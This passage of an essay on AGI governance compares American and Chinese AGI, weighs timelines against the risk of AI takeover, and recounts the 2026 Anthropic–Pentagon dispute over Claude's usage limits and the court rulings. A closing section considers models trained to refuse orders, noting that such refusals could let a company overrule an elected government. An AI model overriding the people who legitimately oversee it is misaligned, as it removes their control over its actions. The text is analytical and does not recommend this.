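Their argument reverses the usual political case, because AGI would change what governments want regardless of what voters want. To that extent, human politics would become secondary once AGI was widely used. But politics need not be secondary now, because workers can still strike, soldiers can still refuse orders and governments still need taxes. This gives people bargaining power that AGI may take away. They could use it to secure protections that are hard to revoke, such as military AI that won't fire on protesters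 or part ownership of AI companies.

These gains would last only if competition did not undo them. A country that gives its citizens a veto over AI could fall behind one that doesn't, and might then abandon the veto. Preventing this would probably require a treaty or a dominant power that could stop others from undercutting such rules. A world government would remove the competition between states on which much of Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends, but it would also have no foreign rivals to restrain it. Early political victories may be temporary unless such an arrangement exists when AGI arrives, and the terms of that arrangement could matter for a very long time.

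### An American or a Chinese AGI

American politicians and AI executives often assume that an AGI under American control would be better for the world than one under Chinese control. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, an online discussion started by someone who is a citizen of neither country, asks for the reasons. (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party, and USG the US government.)

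Defenders of the assumption mostly point to institutions. American presidents face elections, courts, a free press and independent organisations, any of which might stop someone from using early AGI to seize power. A country that votes every four years could also change course during a long takeoff. China's leaders face far fewer constraints, and they have used their power to run a police state in Xinjiang and crush opposition in Hong Kong. One commenter adds that people should first ask whether a country's laboratories are likely to produce an aligned superintelligence, and only then what its government would do with one. This commenter thinks Chinese research pays much less attention to alignment, though another points to evidence that Chinese experts do discuss it, including the risk of extinction.

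The case for China is mainly about distribution. One participant expects the United States to let a few billionaires keep the gains from AGI, and thinks China would share them more fairly. Another replies that Xi Jinping has attacked what he calls "welfarism" and prefers to spend on industry rather than households. American policy may also be easier to change, because if most voters lost their jobs, they might elect a government that promised everyone an income.

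None of this shows what either country would do with superintelligence. The participants are extrapolating from how the two governments treat people they need as workers and taxpayers, and Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect that treatment to change in both countries once the governments no longer need them. The American advantage is also largest for Americans, because foreigners can't vote in American elections and get less protection from American courts.

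The choice is also usually between a longer and a shorter American lead, rather than between one country's AGI and the other's. A commenter describes the more realistic alternatives as China reaching AGI 6 to 12 months after the United States, or 3 to 6 months after. The length of the lead matters mainly if takeoff is fast.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. An American company would very likely lead in 2027 and an American project probably would in 2035, but by 2045 the US and China would be about equally likely to lead. Assuming that AI does not take over, the note estimates that the future is worth 30 to 50% more if automation comes in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a slower transition makes extreme concentration of power less likely. It also estimates that the future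 is worth 55 to 90% more if automation comes in 2035 than in 2045, mainly because authoritarian governments would have more influence by 2045.

These are rough guesses from a note that asks for feedback, and they assume that authoritarian influence is bad, but they are still useful for comparison. By Greenblatt's estimates, moving from almost no effort on safety to close international cooperation raises the chance of avoiding an AI takeover from 25% to 93%, or 3.7-fold. The delay this required would be worth accepting even if it reduced the value of a surviving future by nearly half. That figure overstates the loss, because a treaty that monitored chips in both countries would give China less chance to overtake the United States than a decade of ordinary competition would.

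MacAskill argues that people who want to prevent an AI takeover usually believe a civilisation run by AI would be worse than one run by humans. Since they already make that judgement about the distant future, he argues, they can hardly be consistent if they dismiss comparisons between American and Chinese dominance as hopeless speculation.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was already testing how well American institutions restrain a government that wants control of AI. Anthropic had allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but its terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" instead. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District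 of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth told Amodei that he had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If he refused, the Pentagon would either label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

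The government mainly argues that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how the military fights, within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, complained that Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon call the company in real time to request exceptions. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which made him doubt that the software would keep working when the military needed it. According to press reports, the operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the government's position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business,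 but objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over its lawful military uses.

Anthropic answered that Claude was not reliable enough to select and kill targets on its own, and that AI makes surveillance possible on a scale that lawmakers never anticipated when they wrote existing law. It said it had never tried to block a particular operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he did not object to the use the executive had asked about. He also offered to help the military switch to another supplier. The two limits existed only as contract clauses. Anthropic can't see what the military asks Claude, and can't alter or switch off a model once the military has it.

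The company sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. The courts reached opposite results.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement law, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
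| Is Anthropic such a risk? | No | Yes |
| Why the government acted | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Unlawful | Harmless, if it was an error |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the government had justified its actions with a single four-page memo, written after Trump and Hegseth had announced them. The government had since conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI whose workings nobody fully understands. She thought the government's behaviour was inconsistent with fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Claude essential to national security, the day after the designation Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, and agencies later worked with Anthropic on Mythos.

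Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the appeals court's reasoning. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well, but held that the 2018 law applies to a supplier's actions regardless of its motives. It reasoned that even if Anthropic could not change a model it had already delivered, it shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a supplier openly enforcing its terms, and warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

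The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The two courts disagree more sharply about free speech, where they found different motives behind much the same events. Party doesn't fully explain the appeals court's split. Trump appointed both judges in the majority, but a Republican president also appointed Henderson.

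The dispute was an early, small-scale conflict over who chooses the principles a powerful AI follows, which is also the question behind the world-government argument. Anthropic set limits, and the government could not make it remove them but could punish it for keeping them. Competition weakened Anthropic's position further. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, so Anthropic's refusal did not leave the military without AI. A company's limits bind a government only if the government has no adequate substitute or if every supplier insists on the same limits.

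The appeals court's point about training would matter more for AGI. A contract clause works only if people obey it, but a model trained to refuse certain orders could refuse them itself, much as a soldier might on grounds of conscience. Such refusals could stop a coup, but they could also let a company overrule an elected government. Permitting "all lawful uses" doesn't settle which danger is worse, because someone still has to decide what is lawful, and during a coup that might be the person giving the orders.

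On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for this forecast, since full courts reject most such requests. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not restore its two limits, because Lin also accepted that the Pentagon is free to buy its AI from someone else.
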